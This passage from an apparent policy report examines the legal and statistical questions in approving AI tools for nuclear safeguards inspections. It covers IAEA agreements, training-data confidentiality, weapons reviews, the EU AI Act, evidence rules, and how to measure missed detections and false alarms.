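The rules are clearer when the tool is a physical object. The IAEA may arrange to use its own equipment for measurement and surveillance, but under paragraph 75 it may install that equipment only if the state has agreed and the Subsidiary Arrangements specify it. A new camera with a built-in classifier needs this agreement. Whether a software update to an existing camera needs it depends on how the arrangements describe the camera. An entry that reads "One surveillance camera overlooking the pond" allows more changes than one that gives a model number and a list of functions, so a review should quote the entry.

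Paragraph 75 doesn't apply to software at headquarters, because it needs no installation in the state. The pictures still have to reach headquarters, either with an inspector or over a data link. By 2022 the IAEA was receiving more than 1,790 data streams remotely from 32 states. Article 14 of the Additional Protocol requires the state to permit and protect such transmissions from cameras and measuring devices, including unattended ones. Either side can ask for the details to go into the Subsidiary Arrangements, and transmission must take account of information that the state considers especially sensitive. The article covers communication between inspectors and the IAEA's headquarters or regional offices, so it doesn't authorise a link to a software company's servers.

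A state may prefer the arrangement that needs its consent, because less information leaves the plant if the classifier runs inside the camera and sends out only the marked pictures. But unless the camera also stores the unmarked pictures, the inspectors lose them and can't check what the tool missed. A compromise would be to keep the full record under seal at the site. INFCIRC/153 already has a similar arrangement for especially sensitive design information, which the IAEA can examine on the state's premises without taking a copy away.

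### Using inspection data to train a model

Developers would like to train models on the IAEA's large collection of pictures from real facilities, which states supplied for inspection. Neither model text has a clause about training software, so reviewers have to use the rules on secrecy and how information may be used to decide whether this training is permitted.

Under INFCIRC/153, a state accepts safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that its nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. On a strict reading, images from one state could be used only to verify that state's material, which would rule out training a model for use in another country. On a broader reading, all safeguards work serves the same purpose. Inspectors who learn at one plant what a normal fuel transfer looks like use that knowledge at the next, and nobody considers this a breach. Paragraph 5 also restricts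 disclosing information more clearly than it restricts using it within the IAEA.

The generous reading is more practical when IAEA staff who already have access to the pictures train the model inside the agency. Unlike an inspector, however, a trained model is a file that people can copy, and some models retain details of their training data that a skilled user can extract. If the IAEA gave such a model to a member state for further development, it might disclose another state's information without sending any pictures. Reviewers should therefore treat the model as confidential unless tests give them good reason not to.

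Sharing the pictures with outside developers is much harder to justify, because it means communicating information to an "organization or person", and paragraph 5 has no exception for contractors. A state can presumably waive a protection that exists for its benefit, so its written consent would be the safest basis. The consent should specify which pictures the developers may use, for which tool, and what happens to the model if the state changes its mind, since deleting the pictures doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. The plant's operator may also have to agree, because many of the secrets belong to the company.

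For states with an additional protocol, the IAEA's Board of Governors could settle much of this by adding a rule on training data to the agency's system for protecting confidential information. Article 15 of the protocol requires that system to be stringent and to include principles for handling information, conditions for staff, and procedures for breaches. The Board approves the system and reviews it periodically. One common rule would be simpler than separate permissions from dozens of states, though the national laws that Siserman-Gray and colleagues surveyed may impose further limits.

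### Treaties that approve equipment in advance

Other treaties leave less to interpretation because they require states to agree on inspection equipment beforehand. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed system for an international inspectorate. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose staff draw up a list of equipment for the member states to approve. The host party may not refuse approved equipment that the inspectors need, but it may examine each item at the point of entry and exclude anything that doesn't match the approved description or lacks the OPCW's identifying documents and seals.

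An inspectorate could do the same with software. The list would name an exact version of a model, and the host would compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one on the list. A match would show only that the inspectors had brought the approved model, so someone would have to establish that the model was any good before it went on the list.

OPCW inspectors can run their chemical analyser in a "blinded" mode, which reports only matches with an approved database and hides the plant's other chemicals. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, approves new entries before they are added. The tool can be updated without reopening the whole list because each entry describes one chemical, which a specialist can check separately. Retraining a neural network, however, can change its behaviour everywhere at once, so states couldn't approve the changes one by one.

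The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, allows its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take pictures. The sensors' resolution may be no finer than 30 centimetres for ordinary and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, and 3 metres for radar. Before anyone uses a new aircraft or sensor, experts from the member states examine it and check test pictures of targets on the ground. The treaty calls this certification, and all members may take part. In talks on inspecting warheads, the word usually means the host party's own checks that equipment is safe to use and won't reveal secrets.

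The treaty's members first used film cameras and later agreed on rules for digital ones. In March 2016 Vincent Stewart, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that he was still worried about how much data Russia could collect and how it could process the pictures afterward. In September 2018 the United States at first refused to certify a Russian aircraft with digital sensors, but agreed later that month. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021, after broader disputes about compliance.

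The same problem arises with AI. A limit on resolution restricts the detail in the pictures, but not what software can later work out from them. Getting a camera approved therefore does not necessarily settle what an inspectorate may use the pictures to find out. The treaty does at least require members to use the data only for the treaty's purposes, which is a clearer limit than anything in paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153.

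New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied on simple equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that on-site inspections under treaties of this kind mostly involved simple measurements, such as using a radiation detector to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was not nuclear. The host could examine the equipment on arrival, and a joint commission could adjust technical details without formally amending the treaty, as long as the parties' basic rights stayed the same. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

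A future agreement between two nuclear powers could copy this arrangement for AI, with a commission that approves each version of a tool. Each country would both inspect and host inspections, so both would have an incentive to be reasonable. The IAEA can't offer states this reciprocity, and it would have to negotiate with well over a hundred of them. Review by the Board followed by consultation with the state is more realistic for the IAEA, and the Additional Protocol already provides for this in complementary access.

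### The legal checklist for the pond

Suppose the state with the spent-fuel pond has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The cameras are already in place, and inspectors bring the pictures to Vienna, where the classifier runs. The IAEA's lawyers could work through these questions.

1. *What do the agreement and the Subsidiary Arrangements for this pond actually permit?* The lawyers need the signed texts, not just the models. They should look for the entry on the two cameras and for any description of how inspectors review the pictures.

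2. *Does the tool add equipment at the site?* It doesn't, so the IAEA needs no new agreement on installation. Moving the classifier into the cameras would change this answer.

3. *Does it obtain new information from the pictures?* It doesn't, because the tool looks only for what inspectors already look for. The intended-use statement should expressly forbid identifying workers or estimating how much the plant produces.

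4. *Has anyone demonstrated that it is technically feasible?* The lawyers may conclude that the tool is only a reading aid. They should still ask for a written test report, which would satisfy paragraph 74 if a state later persuaded the Board or a tribunal that the tool was a new method.

5. *Does the Board have to agree?* Article 6 of the protocol doesn't apply, because inspectors don't use the tool during complementary access. The IAEA must still authorise the software internally before inspectors can use it routinely.

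6. *Could its alarms interfere unduly with the plant?* An inspector first compares each marked sequence with the operator's declarations, so most false alarms should never reach the operator. The review needs an estimate of how many would.

7. *Who can see the pictures, the marks and the scores?* Access should be limited to staff who need it for their safeguards duties. The marks are confidential too, because together they show when the plant moves its fuel.

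8. *Where did the training pictures come from?* This is the most likely obstacle. If they came from ponds in other states, the IAEA needs a record of each source and of who handled the pictures. If an outside company trained the model, the IAEA also needs the written consent of every state whose pictures the company received.

9. *What will the IAEA tell the state?* It probably has no duty to announce the tool, but a short description in advance would be sensible. If a marked sequence leads to a question under the protocol, the state must have a chance to answer before the IAEA draws a conclusion, and the IAEA must report the result within 30 days of establishing it. The inspector should be able to show the state the pictures themselves, since the score alone gives it nothing to answer.

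## Checking weapons law, AI regulation and rules on evidence

Even if a safeguards agreement permits a tool, other laws may restrict how an inspectorate or a state uses it. Weapons law is the natural place to start because it already obliges states to review new military technology before using it.

### What an Article 36 review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. It requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty has more than 170 states parties and is unrelated to the IAEA's additional protocol. The drafters did not define the key terms, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, works out what they mean for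 AI.

A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method of warfare is the way armed forces use weapons or means, such as bombing from high altitude. The pond classifier is none of these, since it only finds casks in pictures for an inspector. The IAEA is not a party to the protocol, so the duty could fall only on a state that wanted the same software for its armed forces.

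### Tools that also serve targeting

A state might write software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images to check whether a treaty partner is keeping to an agreed number. In a war, its air force would want the same coordinates. Buchan accepts the view that a surveillance system needs an Article 36 review if it collects and processes information for targeting, but not if it only maps terrain or helps with navigation. He applies this to Gospel, which Israel used to identify buildings as possible targets in Gaza, even though analysts vetted its suggestions and officers made the final decisions. By the same reasoning, the missile software would not be exempt just because an analyst checked every launcher it found.

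The review is due as soon as the state sees a military use. Buchan gives the example of surveillance software developed for the police, which a state must review once it decides the software would be useful in an armed conflict. States also differ in what they review. The United States is not a party to the protocol, and its policy is to review only weapons and weapon systems, so the same launcher software might need a review in one country and not in another.

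Bolat and Saimova point out that some long-range drones suitable for monitoring could also deliver a nuclear weapon. Their threshold comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement that covers drones able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A small drone that maps radiation around a building is far below this. An Article 36 review concerns a system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, so a large inspection drone doesn't become a weapon just because somebody could arm it. The host party may still refuse to let one fly over its bases. Bolat and Saimova suggest limiting the range and payload of inspection drones and keeping them separate from fleets that could carry weapons, which would help with this objection whatever the legal classification.

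The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) recommends spending less effort on categorizing systems. It notes that some military AI, such as a vehicle that gathers intelligence but cannot cause physical harm, doesn't fit neatly into any category. Reviewers can instead list what the system does and ask whether international law regulates any of those functions. This approach also works better for verification. For example, a program that searches social media for nuclear scientists isn't a weapon, but it raises privacy questions under human rights law.

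### What to borrow from weapons reviews

An inspectorate could copy the timing of weapons reviews under Article 36. The duty to review begins when a state studies a weapon, although Buchan thinks a light review is enough at that stage and a more thorough one should follow during development. An early review of a safeguards tool might reveal that the developers plan to train it on another state's pictures. The lawyers could then object before the model is trained on them.

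Approval can also come with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed, unmanned vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well in other conditions. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist to make sure they use it only in those good conditions. A checklist for the pond tool might require a clean lens, normal lighting and a camera in its original position.

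The lawyers need to understand the test results well enough to question them, though they don't have to be engineers. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain a system's excellent record, its compliance with the law may be partly due to luck. He says the technical experts must satisfy the lawyers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to impose strict limits on the system or reject it.

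A state that buys a weapon must also do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another state's conclusion. Under the same rule, the IAEA could use the Joint Research Centre's results for its footage tool as evidence, but would still have to judge the tool for its own cameras and sites. According to the Lieber Institute article, companies often hold most of the test data, and contracts and trade secrets can prevent them from sharing it. An inspectorate should therefore make access to the data a condition of purchase, while it still has some bargaining power.

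The legal test used in weapons reviews is poorly suited to inspection software. In an Article 36 review, a state determines whether using a weapon would be unlawful, and it doesn't have to consider how efficient the weapon is. An inspectorate that applied the same test would approve camera software that misses half the casks, because missing them breaks no rule of war.

Article 36 also lets each state review its own weapons, usually in secret. Secrecy is understandable for weapons, but a state under inspection has little reason to trust an approval it knows nothing about. The duty hasn't even ensured that reviews take place. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct them, though a few more may do so in secret. A treaty clause requiring a review of verification tools would need to specify who conducts the review and who receives the result.

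### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI according to the risk of its use, banning some practices and applying its most demanding rules to uses it classifies as high-risk. It applies to companies and public bodies that supply AI systems in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere, and to those in the EU that use the systems in their work. The Act is relevant to nuclear safeguards because the Euratom inspectorate is part of the European Commission and the IAEA has its headquarters in Vienna.

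The Act's main exclusion covers systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever the user is, according to the text of *Article 2* reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A defence ministry that runs a warhead classifier under a disarmament treaty would probably be outside the Act, as would an intelligence agency that studies foreign missile bases. A national nuclear regulator that keeps accounts of fuel at civilian power stations would probably be inside it. Two such bodies could use the same software under different rules, because a recital reprinted by the consultancy DATUREX places a civilian system outside the Act when it is used for defence or national security.

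It is less clear whether the AI Act applies to the Euratom inspectorate. The Act covers EU institutions, and its national security exclusion is a poor fit for inspectors who check civilian material across the whole Union. A better argument for exempting them is that the Act is based on Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concern data protection and the internal market, while the inspectors get their powers from the separate Euratom Treaty. Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty prevents the EU's other treaties from overriding its provisions. But the Euratom Treaty has no rules on AI for the Act to override. The inspectorate would be safest assuming that the Act applies except where a particular duty would obstruct an inspection.

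This would mean little for the footage tool that Euratom is introducing. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. Nuclear safeguards are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and software that looks for fuel movements doesn't seem to fit any of the entries. If the tool also identified workers by their faces, it could become high-risk. The Act also bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, which limits what an open-source search tool may do.

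The EU postponed the high-risk rules when it amended the Act in July 2026. The table combines the dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* with those in Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Definitions, scope and most banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models, except the fines for their providers | 2 August 2025 |
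| Most remaining rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Banned practices added in 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

### What the IAEA's immunities change

The Act exempts international organisations when they use AI for law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or its members, but safeguards inspections are neither of these. Since the drafters exempted only this kind of use, they presumably expected the Act to cover international organisations otherwise. On its wording alone, the Act therefore appears to apply to the IAEA as a user of AI in the Union.

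But enforcing the Act against the IAEA would be almost impossible. Under the 1959 agreement on its privileges and immunities, the agency is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives immunity, and nobody may search its premises or archives. Its headquarters agreement with Austria gives it similar protection and lets it make its own regulations for the site. Immunity normally prevents enforcement without removing the underlying duty, so lawyers could still argue about whether the Act binds the IAEA. The agency could avoid the argument by adopting the useful parts of the Act as internal policy.

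A company that supplies the IAEA has no such immunity. The amending regulation published on EUR-Lex gives the European Commission's AI Office powers over certain systems, including most of those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials may demand access to the system, enter business premises and copy data. If the company's servers held surveillance pictures, the IAEA could claim that its records are protected wherever they are, but it might have to do so after officials had already arrived. This is another reason to keep the pictures off a supplier's servers.

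Using an openly available model inside the agency would reduce the problem. The IAEA's *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* reports that participants expected the future of AI to be "likely open-source" and thought the safeguards department might have to adapt its legal and procurement rules. With such a model, the IAEA would have to do the testing and keep the records that it could otherwise require of a supplier.

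### Three conditions for human control

Neither weapons law nor the AI Act settles how much a person must do before a machine's output can count against a state. Bolat and Saimova propose defining human control in verification to require, at minimum, that officials authorise the task, can stop the system, and sign off its assessments before these count as evidence. The officials also need records of what the system did, an explanation good enough for a review, and an institution that can correct the result.

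An intended-use statement can meet the first condition for any tool, as long as nobody moves a tool approved for one pond to a factory without a new decision.

The second condition makes the most sense for drones and software agents, because they act on their own. It adds little for the pond classifier, which reviews pictures taken weeks earlier. An inspector can stop the program, but that doesn't help if the program has already missed a cask. The random sample of unmarked pictures is more useful here.

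The third condition protects a state from a false accusation but does less to prevent a missed violation. An inspector can look at a sequence the classifier marks and reject the alarm, but if the classifier marks nothing, there is no assessment to sign. The condition should therefore also cover negative results by requiring someone to sign that unmarked footage counts as reviewed and to record how much of it a person has seen.

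A warhead classifier behind an information barrier is the hardest case, because the inspector cannot check its answer. A signature can confirm only that the approved device ran under the agreed procedure, not that the answer is right. Bolat and Saimova's condition would be misleading here if anyone took the signature as proof of a right answer. The parties would have to agree in advance that a correctly run procedure is good enough.

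Signing may also become a formality. An inspector who has approved two hundred correct alarms may not check the next one carefully, and only tests with inspectors can show whether they catch the machine's mistakes. Even so, the signature legally identifies the person who has to explain the decision.

### What an accused state should be able to see

Suppose the pond tool marks an object as a cask that the operator never declared, and the inspector agrees that it looks like a cask. The state should be allowed to see the pictures, with their times and the camera's location, because it may be able to show that the object was a cleaning machine. It should also know which version of the tool marked the pictures, what the tool was approved to do, and how often it made mistakes in testing. If the case goes further, the state needs the record of how the pictures travelled from the camera to the inspector.

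That record matters because genuine data can end up in the wrong context. Bolat and Saimova describe how someone could falsify a drone's satellite-navigation signal so that its readings appear to come from somewhere else. An accurate radiation measurement could then support a false accusation. Bolat and Saimova want states to be able to challenge both the data and the way inspectors collected it, with independent experts reviewing disputed technical findings. Satellite images need the same treatment because they may be forged.

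The strongest objection to full disclosure is that it would help a state cheat. With the model in hand, a state could try different ways of hiding a cask until the software stopped flagging it. The file might also contain pictures from other countries or reveal which government supplied a tip. These are good reasons to withhold the model, other states' data and some sources, but not the pictures that the accusation is based on.

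EU law has a model for this kind of compromise. Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can also see the file, except for the authorities' internal documents, on terms that protect business secrets. The two sides negotiate those terms, and the AI Office sets them if they can't agree. An inspectorate could adopt a similar procedure, but an independent expert bound to secrecy should settle disputes over access, since the inspectorate would have an interest in the outcome. The expert could run the tool on the disputed pictures and report whether it behaved as described, without giving the state a copy of the tool.

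### What courts have done with machine evidence

No ruling on AI in nuclear verification is known, so Bolat and Saimova collect cases about other technologies. Their table needs checking because several entries contain remarks such as "For your article, it is useful as a bridge", which look like leftover chatbot output. Bolat and Saimova disclose that they used ChatGPT to help with the literature search, structure and wording, and they take responsibility for the content.

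One of the cases is *Al Mahdi*, in which the International Criminal Court convicted a man in 2016 of attacking historic and religious buildings in Timbuktu, Mali. The evidence included satellite images, but Al Mahdi admitted his guilt, so the judges didn't have to resolve a dispute about whether the images were reliable. Bolat and Saimova's table lists the case as an example of how such images can meet legal standards and face challenge from the other side. The case is a precedent for using images alongside other evidence, but it offers little guidance on how a state could contest them.

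*State v. Loomis* is more useful because the defendant did object. A Wisconsin court had sentenced Eric Loomis after receiving a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Loomis could check much of the information that went into his score, but not how the program weighed it, because the company that made it kept the formula secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not as the deciding factor, and required warnings about the program's limits.

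A rule that a score must not be decisive is hard to enforce, because even the person deciding may not know how much the score influenced them. Verification could use the stricter test of whether a finding would still stand if the score were deleted from the file. The finding about the pond would stand if the pictures clearly show a cask. At a reprocessing plant, where software finds an unusual pattern in instrument readings, the finding would stand only if samples or other measurements supported it.

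In *City of Sioux City v. Jacobsma* (2015), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a scheme for fining car owners on the evidence of speed cameras. The law could presume that the owner was responsible, provided the owner had a chance to rebut this. Such a presumption is reasonable when the claim is specific. The vaguer an AI tool's output is, the less an inspectorate should expect a state to disprove it. A state accused of moving a cask on a particular night can produce the crane's records and the people who were working, but it can't prove that it has no secret material anywhere on its territory.

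These cases have limited value for safeguards because the IAEA, unlike a criminal prosecutor, does not have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Its Board can act when the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has not gone to weapons, even if nobody has shown that any did. Requiring criminal proof could delay action until the state had a bomb. A government accused of breaking a treaty also can't rely on the fair-trial rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect people and companies.

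The distinction is less clear when a finding leads to action against individuals. Bolat and Saimova note that verification results can contribute to sanctions and prosecutions. If a prosecutor used the pond pictures against a plant manager, the manager would have the full rights of a defendant, including the right to challenge the evidence. The inspectorate can't know which of its files will be used in court, so it should keep the originals and processing records for all of them.

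### Who answers for an error

Responsibility for a false accusation could fall on the developer, the inspector who signed the finding or the organisation that approved the tool. From the accused state's point of view, it should fall on the organisation, which made the accusation and can withdraw it. Under a bilateral treaty, the organisation would be the inspecting state, which is responsible under international law for what its inspectors do and can't avoid that responsibility by blaming a contractor's software.

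A state would find it difficult to obtain compensation from the IAEA. National courts generally cannot hear a claim against the agency unless it waives its immunity. Under safeguards agreements, claims between the state and the IAEA for damage caused by safeguards are normally settled under international law, but the agreements don't set an amount or define fault. The agency could argue that an honest mistake is not a breach if it tested the tool properly and gave the state a chance to respond. Its main defence would then be the record of its review. If the agency had skipped the review, that failure would be the state's best argument.

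The developer may be liable to the agency under their contract, and the inspector may face internal discipline. But it would be unfair to blame an inspector for missing a cask in footage that the approved procedure did not require anyone to watch. The official who approved the procedure should answer for that, so the approval also needs to record that official's name.

For most states, a prompt public correction would matter more than money. Correcting a tool's error is more complicated than correcting one person's, because the same version may have made the same error in dozens of countries. The inspectorate should therefore record which version it used for each finding. If it discovers a fault, it can rerun the affected footage, tell every state whose assessment changes, and reopen the cases in which the tool had found nothing.

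## Measuring missed violations and false alarms

Even a tool that the safeguards agreement permits may be too inaccurate to use. The agreement sets no accuracy requirement for judgements about pictures, so reviewers have to choose one and decide how to test whether a tool meets it. They can borrow much from the IAEA, which has long planned its inspections around numerical goals.

### From a safeguards goal to a number

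The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, which its 2022 glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg if the enrichment is lower.

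Detection also has to come in time. The glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. Plutonium metal takes 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

The pond holds plutonium in spent fuel, so the relevant time is one to three months. In the invented case, inspectors collect the pictures every 90 days. If a cask left on the first day, even a perfect classifier could not flag it until about day 90, when the state might already have finished the metal parts. To detect the removal sooner, the inspectors would have to collect the pictures more often or receive them over a data link. A test should therefore count a detection as a success only if it comes before the deadline.

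The IAEA also sets a detection probability for its activities. One example in the glossary is a check of fresh fuel with a 50% chance of finding gross defects, which are items with most or all of their material missing. Repeating the check independently raises the chance of finding the defect to 75% with two checks and 94% with four. But repeated checks by the same software aren't independent, because a model that fails to recognise a cask under a tarpaulin will probably fail again next quarter.

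### The IAEA's sampling formula

When inspectors can't measure every item in a store, they check a random sample. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr explain that the IAEA plans for the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to supply a significant quantity. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

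Here N is the number of items in the store, and d is the number the state would have to empty or replace to obtain one significant quantity. The inspectors are willing to accept a chance β of missing all of these d items, and n is the number of items they must check.

The probability that any one item is left out of the sample is 1 − n/N, so the probability that all d defective items are left out is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

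Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. A state would need ten cans to obtain 8 kg, so N = 200 and d = 10. If the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all ten, β = 0.1 and n = 41.1, which they round up to 42. The formula is an approximation because it treats the ten cans as independent. An exact calculation gives 41, so the formula slightly overestimates n here.

The formula assumes that every can holds the same amount, and a violator could exploit that assumption. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* considers an operator who takes all the material from as few items as possible. If eight of the 200 cans happened to hold 1 kg each, the operator would need only those eight, and the inspectors would have to check 51 cans instead of 42.

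The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every defective can they check. Planners distinguish the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it, and *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* describes training that covers both. An AI tool's detection rate is the second of these probabilities. If software recognises an empty can only 80% of the time, the chance of missing all ten with a sample of 42 rises from about 9% to about 16%. Inspectors would have to check 52 cans to bring it down to 10%. The IAEA could allow for an imperfect tool in its existing plans, as long as it knew the tool's detection rate.

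The formula can also set the sample size for the pond, where the intended-use statement requires an inspector to view a random sample of unmarked pictures but doesn't say how many. If loading a cask takes 12 hours, the cask appears in 72 pictures from each camera, or 144 of the 25,920 pictures. With N = 25,920, d = 144 and β = 0.1, the inspector has to view 412 pictures, which takes about 35 minutes at five seconds each. This is a quick way to catch the tool's misses, but only if loading is slow. If a crew could load the cask in two hours, only 24 pictures would show it and the inspector would need to view 2,372.

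### How many events a tool must catch

If a tool catches every cask in a test, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of casks. A tool with a true detection rate of 90% would catch 10 in a row about 35% of the time, but 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. So if a tool catches 29 out of 29, reviewers can say with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 90%. In general, to show a rate of at least r with 95% confidence, a tool must catch all k events in a test, where k is the smallest whole number for which r^k is no more than 0.05.

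| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Events needed with no misses | Events needed if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A test that allows no misses often fails good tools. A tool that detects 99% of violations has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 in a 59-event test. If the test has 93 events and allows one miss, the tool's chance of passing rises to 76%. The larger test is more expensive, but it is less likely to reject a good tool.

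Reviewers have to set the number of events before the test starts. If developers can keep adding events until the result looks good, or try twenty versions and submit the best, a mediocre tool may pass. Reviewers also have to count events rather than pictures. The 144 pictures of one cask are nearly identical, so a tool that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest.

Readers can use the table to interpret developers' claims. The Joint Research Centre says its footage tool for Euratom finds everything that matters. If the tool found every relevant event in a test, that would show a detection rate of at least 86% with 20 events and at least 94% with 50. The strength of a developer's claim of 100% accuracy on simulated data also depends on the number of test cases, and the result covers only the simulated conditions.

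### False alarms across 1,400 cameras

Suppose each of the IAEA's roughly 1,400 cameras takes a picture every five minutes, for a total of 403,200 pictures a day. If software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, inspectors get about 403 false alarms a day, or 147,000 a year. Checking these at five minutes each would take about 34 hours of work a day, but inspectors would save far more time by not viewing the other pictures.

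Nearly every alarm would be false. If states made three undeclared movements in a year and the software caught all of them, about one alarm in 49,000 would be real. An inspector could work for years without seeing a real alarm. The tests with inspectors should measure how well people keep looking under those conditions.

The number of alarms also depends on how the software groups pictures. A trolley left beside a pond for three hours would appear in 36 pictures from one camera, but an inspector needs to look at it only once. Reviewers should therefore count marked sequences, because their number determines the workload.

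Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is nearly useless for this kind of tool. At the pond, software that never marked anything would miss an undeclared cask in 144 pictures but be right about the other 25,776, giving it an accuracy of 99.4%. Reviewers need separate figures for missed violations and false alarms.

Ordinary footage is plentiful, so false alarms are much easier to measure than misses. About 3,000 independent pictures without a false alarm are enough to show a false alarm rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Pictures taken ten minutes apart are not independent, so two weeks of footage from the pond's cameras is not enough, even though it contains more than 3,000 pictures. Good test footage would cover different seasons, several ponds and, above all, refuelling, when the crane and the crew are busiest.

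### Why a random test set misleads

Developers usually divide their data at random, train the tool on one part and test it on the other. This estimates how the tool will perform if future cases resemble past ones, but a state that wants to hide something can make its activities differ from those past cases.

The lowest detection rate under any condition the state can arrange matters more than the average. Suppose the pond tool catches 99% of casks under normal lighting but only 40% when the hall is dim, and 5% of the test events took place in dim light. Its average detection rate is 96%. But the operator controls the lights, and if the operator knows or guesses that the software is poor in dim light, they can dim the hall and reduce the chance of detection to 40%, however rare dim light was in the test.

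A state may not know the tool's obscure weaknesses, but it can find others. Anyone who works in the hall can see where the cameras point and which corners are dark, and a state can train its own classifier on similar pictures and look for ways to fool it. An inspectorate could reasonably give less weight to a weakness that is hard to discover, but it still has to find out that the weakness exists.

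Accuracy can fall steeply in tools that read radiation measurements. Nuclear materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a gamma spectrum is a count of the rays at each energy. Software can use the peaks in the spectrum to work out what fraction of a sample's uranium is uranium-235. In *Machine Learning technique for isotopic determination of radioisotopes using HPGe γ-ray spectra*, Khatiwada, Klasky and colleagues (2023) at the Los Alamos National Laboratory trained several kinds of model on simulated spectra from spheres, cylinders and hollow shells of uranium and plutonium.

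When the team trained and tested the models only on bare cylinders, the average error in the uranium-235 fraction was between 0.0007 and 0.0023, depending on the model. When the team trained them on bare spheres and tested them on bare cylinders, the average error for most models was 0.10 to 0.15. An error of that size could make uranium enriched to 10% look highly enriched, or make some highly enriched uranium look low-enriched. The material was the same in both cases, but an object's shape affects how much of its own radiation it absorbs.

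Shielding had a similar effect. Models trained only on bare cylinders had average errors of 0.10 to 0.15 for uranium behind shielding. Most models trained on shielded cylinders had errors below 0.01 on bare ones. Varied training data therefore helps if someone has anticipated the variation.

The team also tested the models on real sources, including 14 measurements of uranium oxide and 14 of plutonium oxide. A fully connected neural network did best and was about as accurate as FRAM, an established program that doesn't use machine learning. On the combined simulations, however, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had done best. For uranium, its average error was 0.004, against 0.15 for the neural network before the team subtracted the background from the spectra. An inspectorate that chose its model from the simulated results would therefore have picked one that was less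 accurate on real sources.

### Measurements of real material

Some tests on real objects have gone well. *Machine learning framework for predicting uranium enrichments* (2024), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports a model that assigned 98% of uranium hexafluoride samples to the right enrichment. Uranium hexafluoride is the compound that enrichment plants process, and it travels in steel cylinders. The model's relative errors had a standard deviation of 2.23%, compared with 11.51% for GEM, an existing program. This is good evidence that the model works on ordinary cylinders, which come in a few standard types, but it doesn't show how the model would perform if someone altered a cylinder to deceive the detector.

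Other studies have too few real samples to support firm conclusions. Xie, Weng and Byun tested a neural network on four samples of low-level radioactive waste that were not used in its training. It averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 83% for the conventional method. Testing on samples outside the training data was right, but with only four, one unusual sample could account for the difference.

Old measurements could supply more cases, but many need work first. According to *Dense Autoencoders, Clustering Techniques, and Semi-Supervised Learning for HPGe Gamma-Spectra* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, inconsistent labels make historical gamma data less useful for training. They are a bigger problem in testing, because a wrong label makes a correct answer look like an error. In safeguards, the label is often what the operator declared, which is what inspectors are supposed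 to check. The inspectorate should therefore independently measure the contents of at least some test objects.

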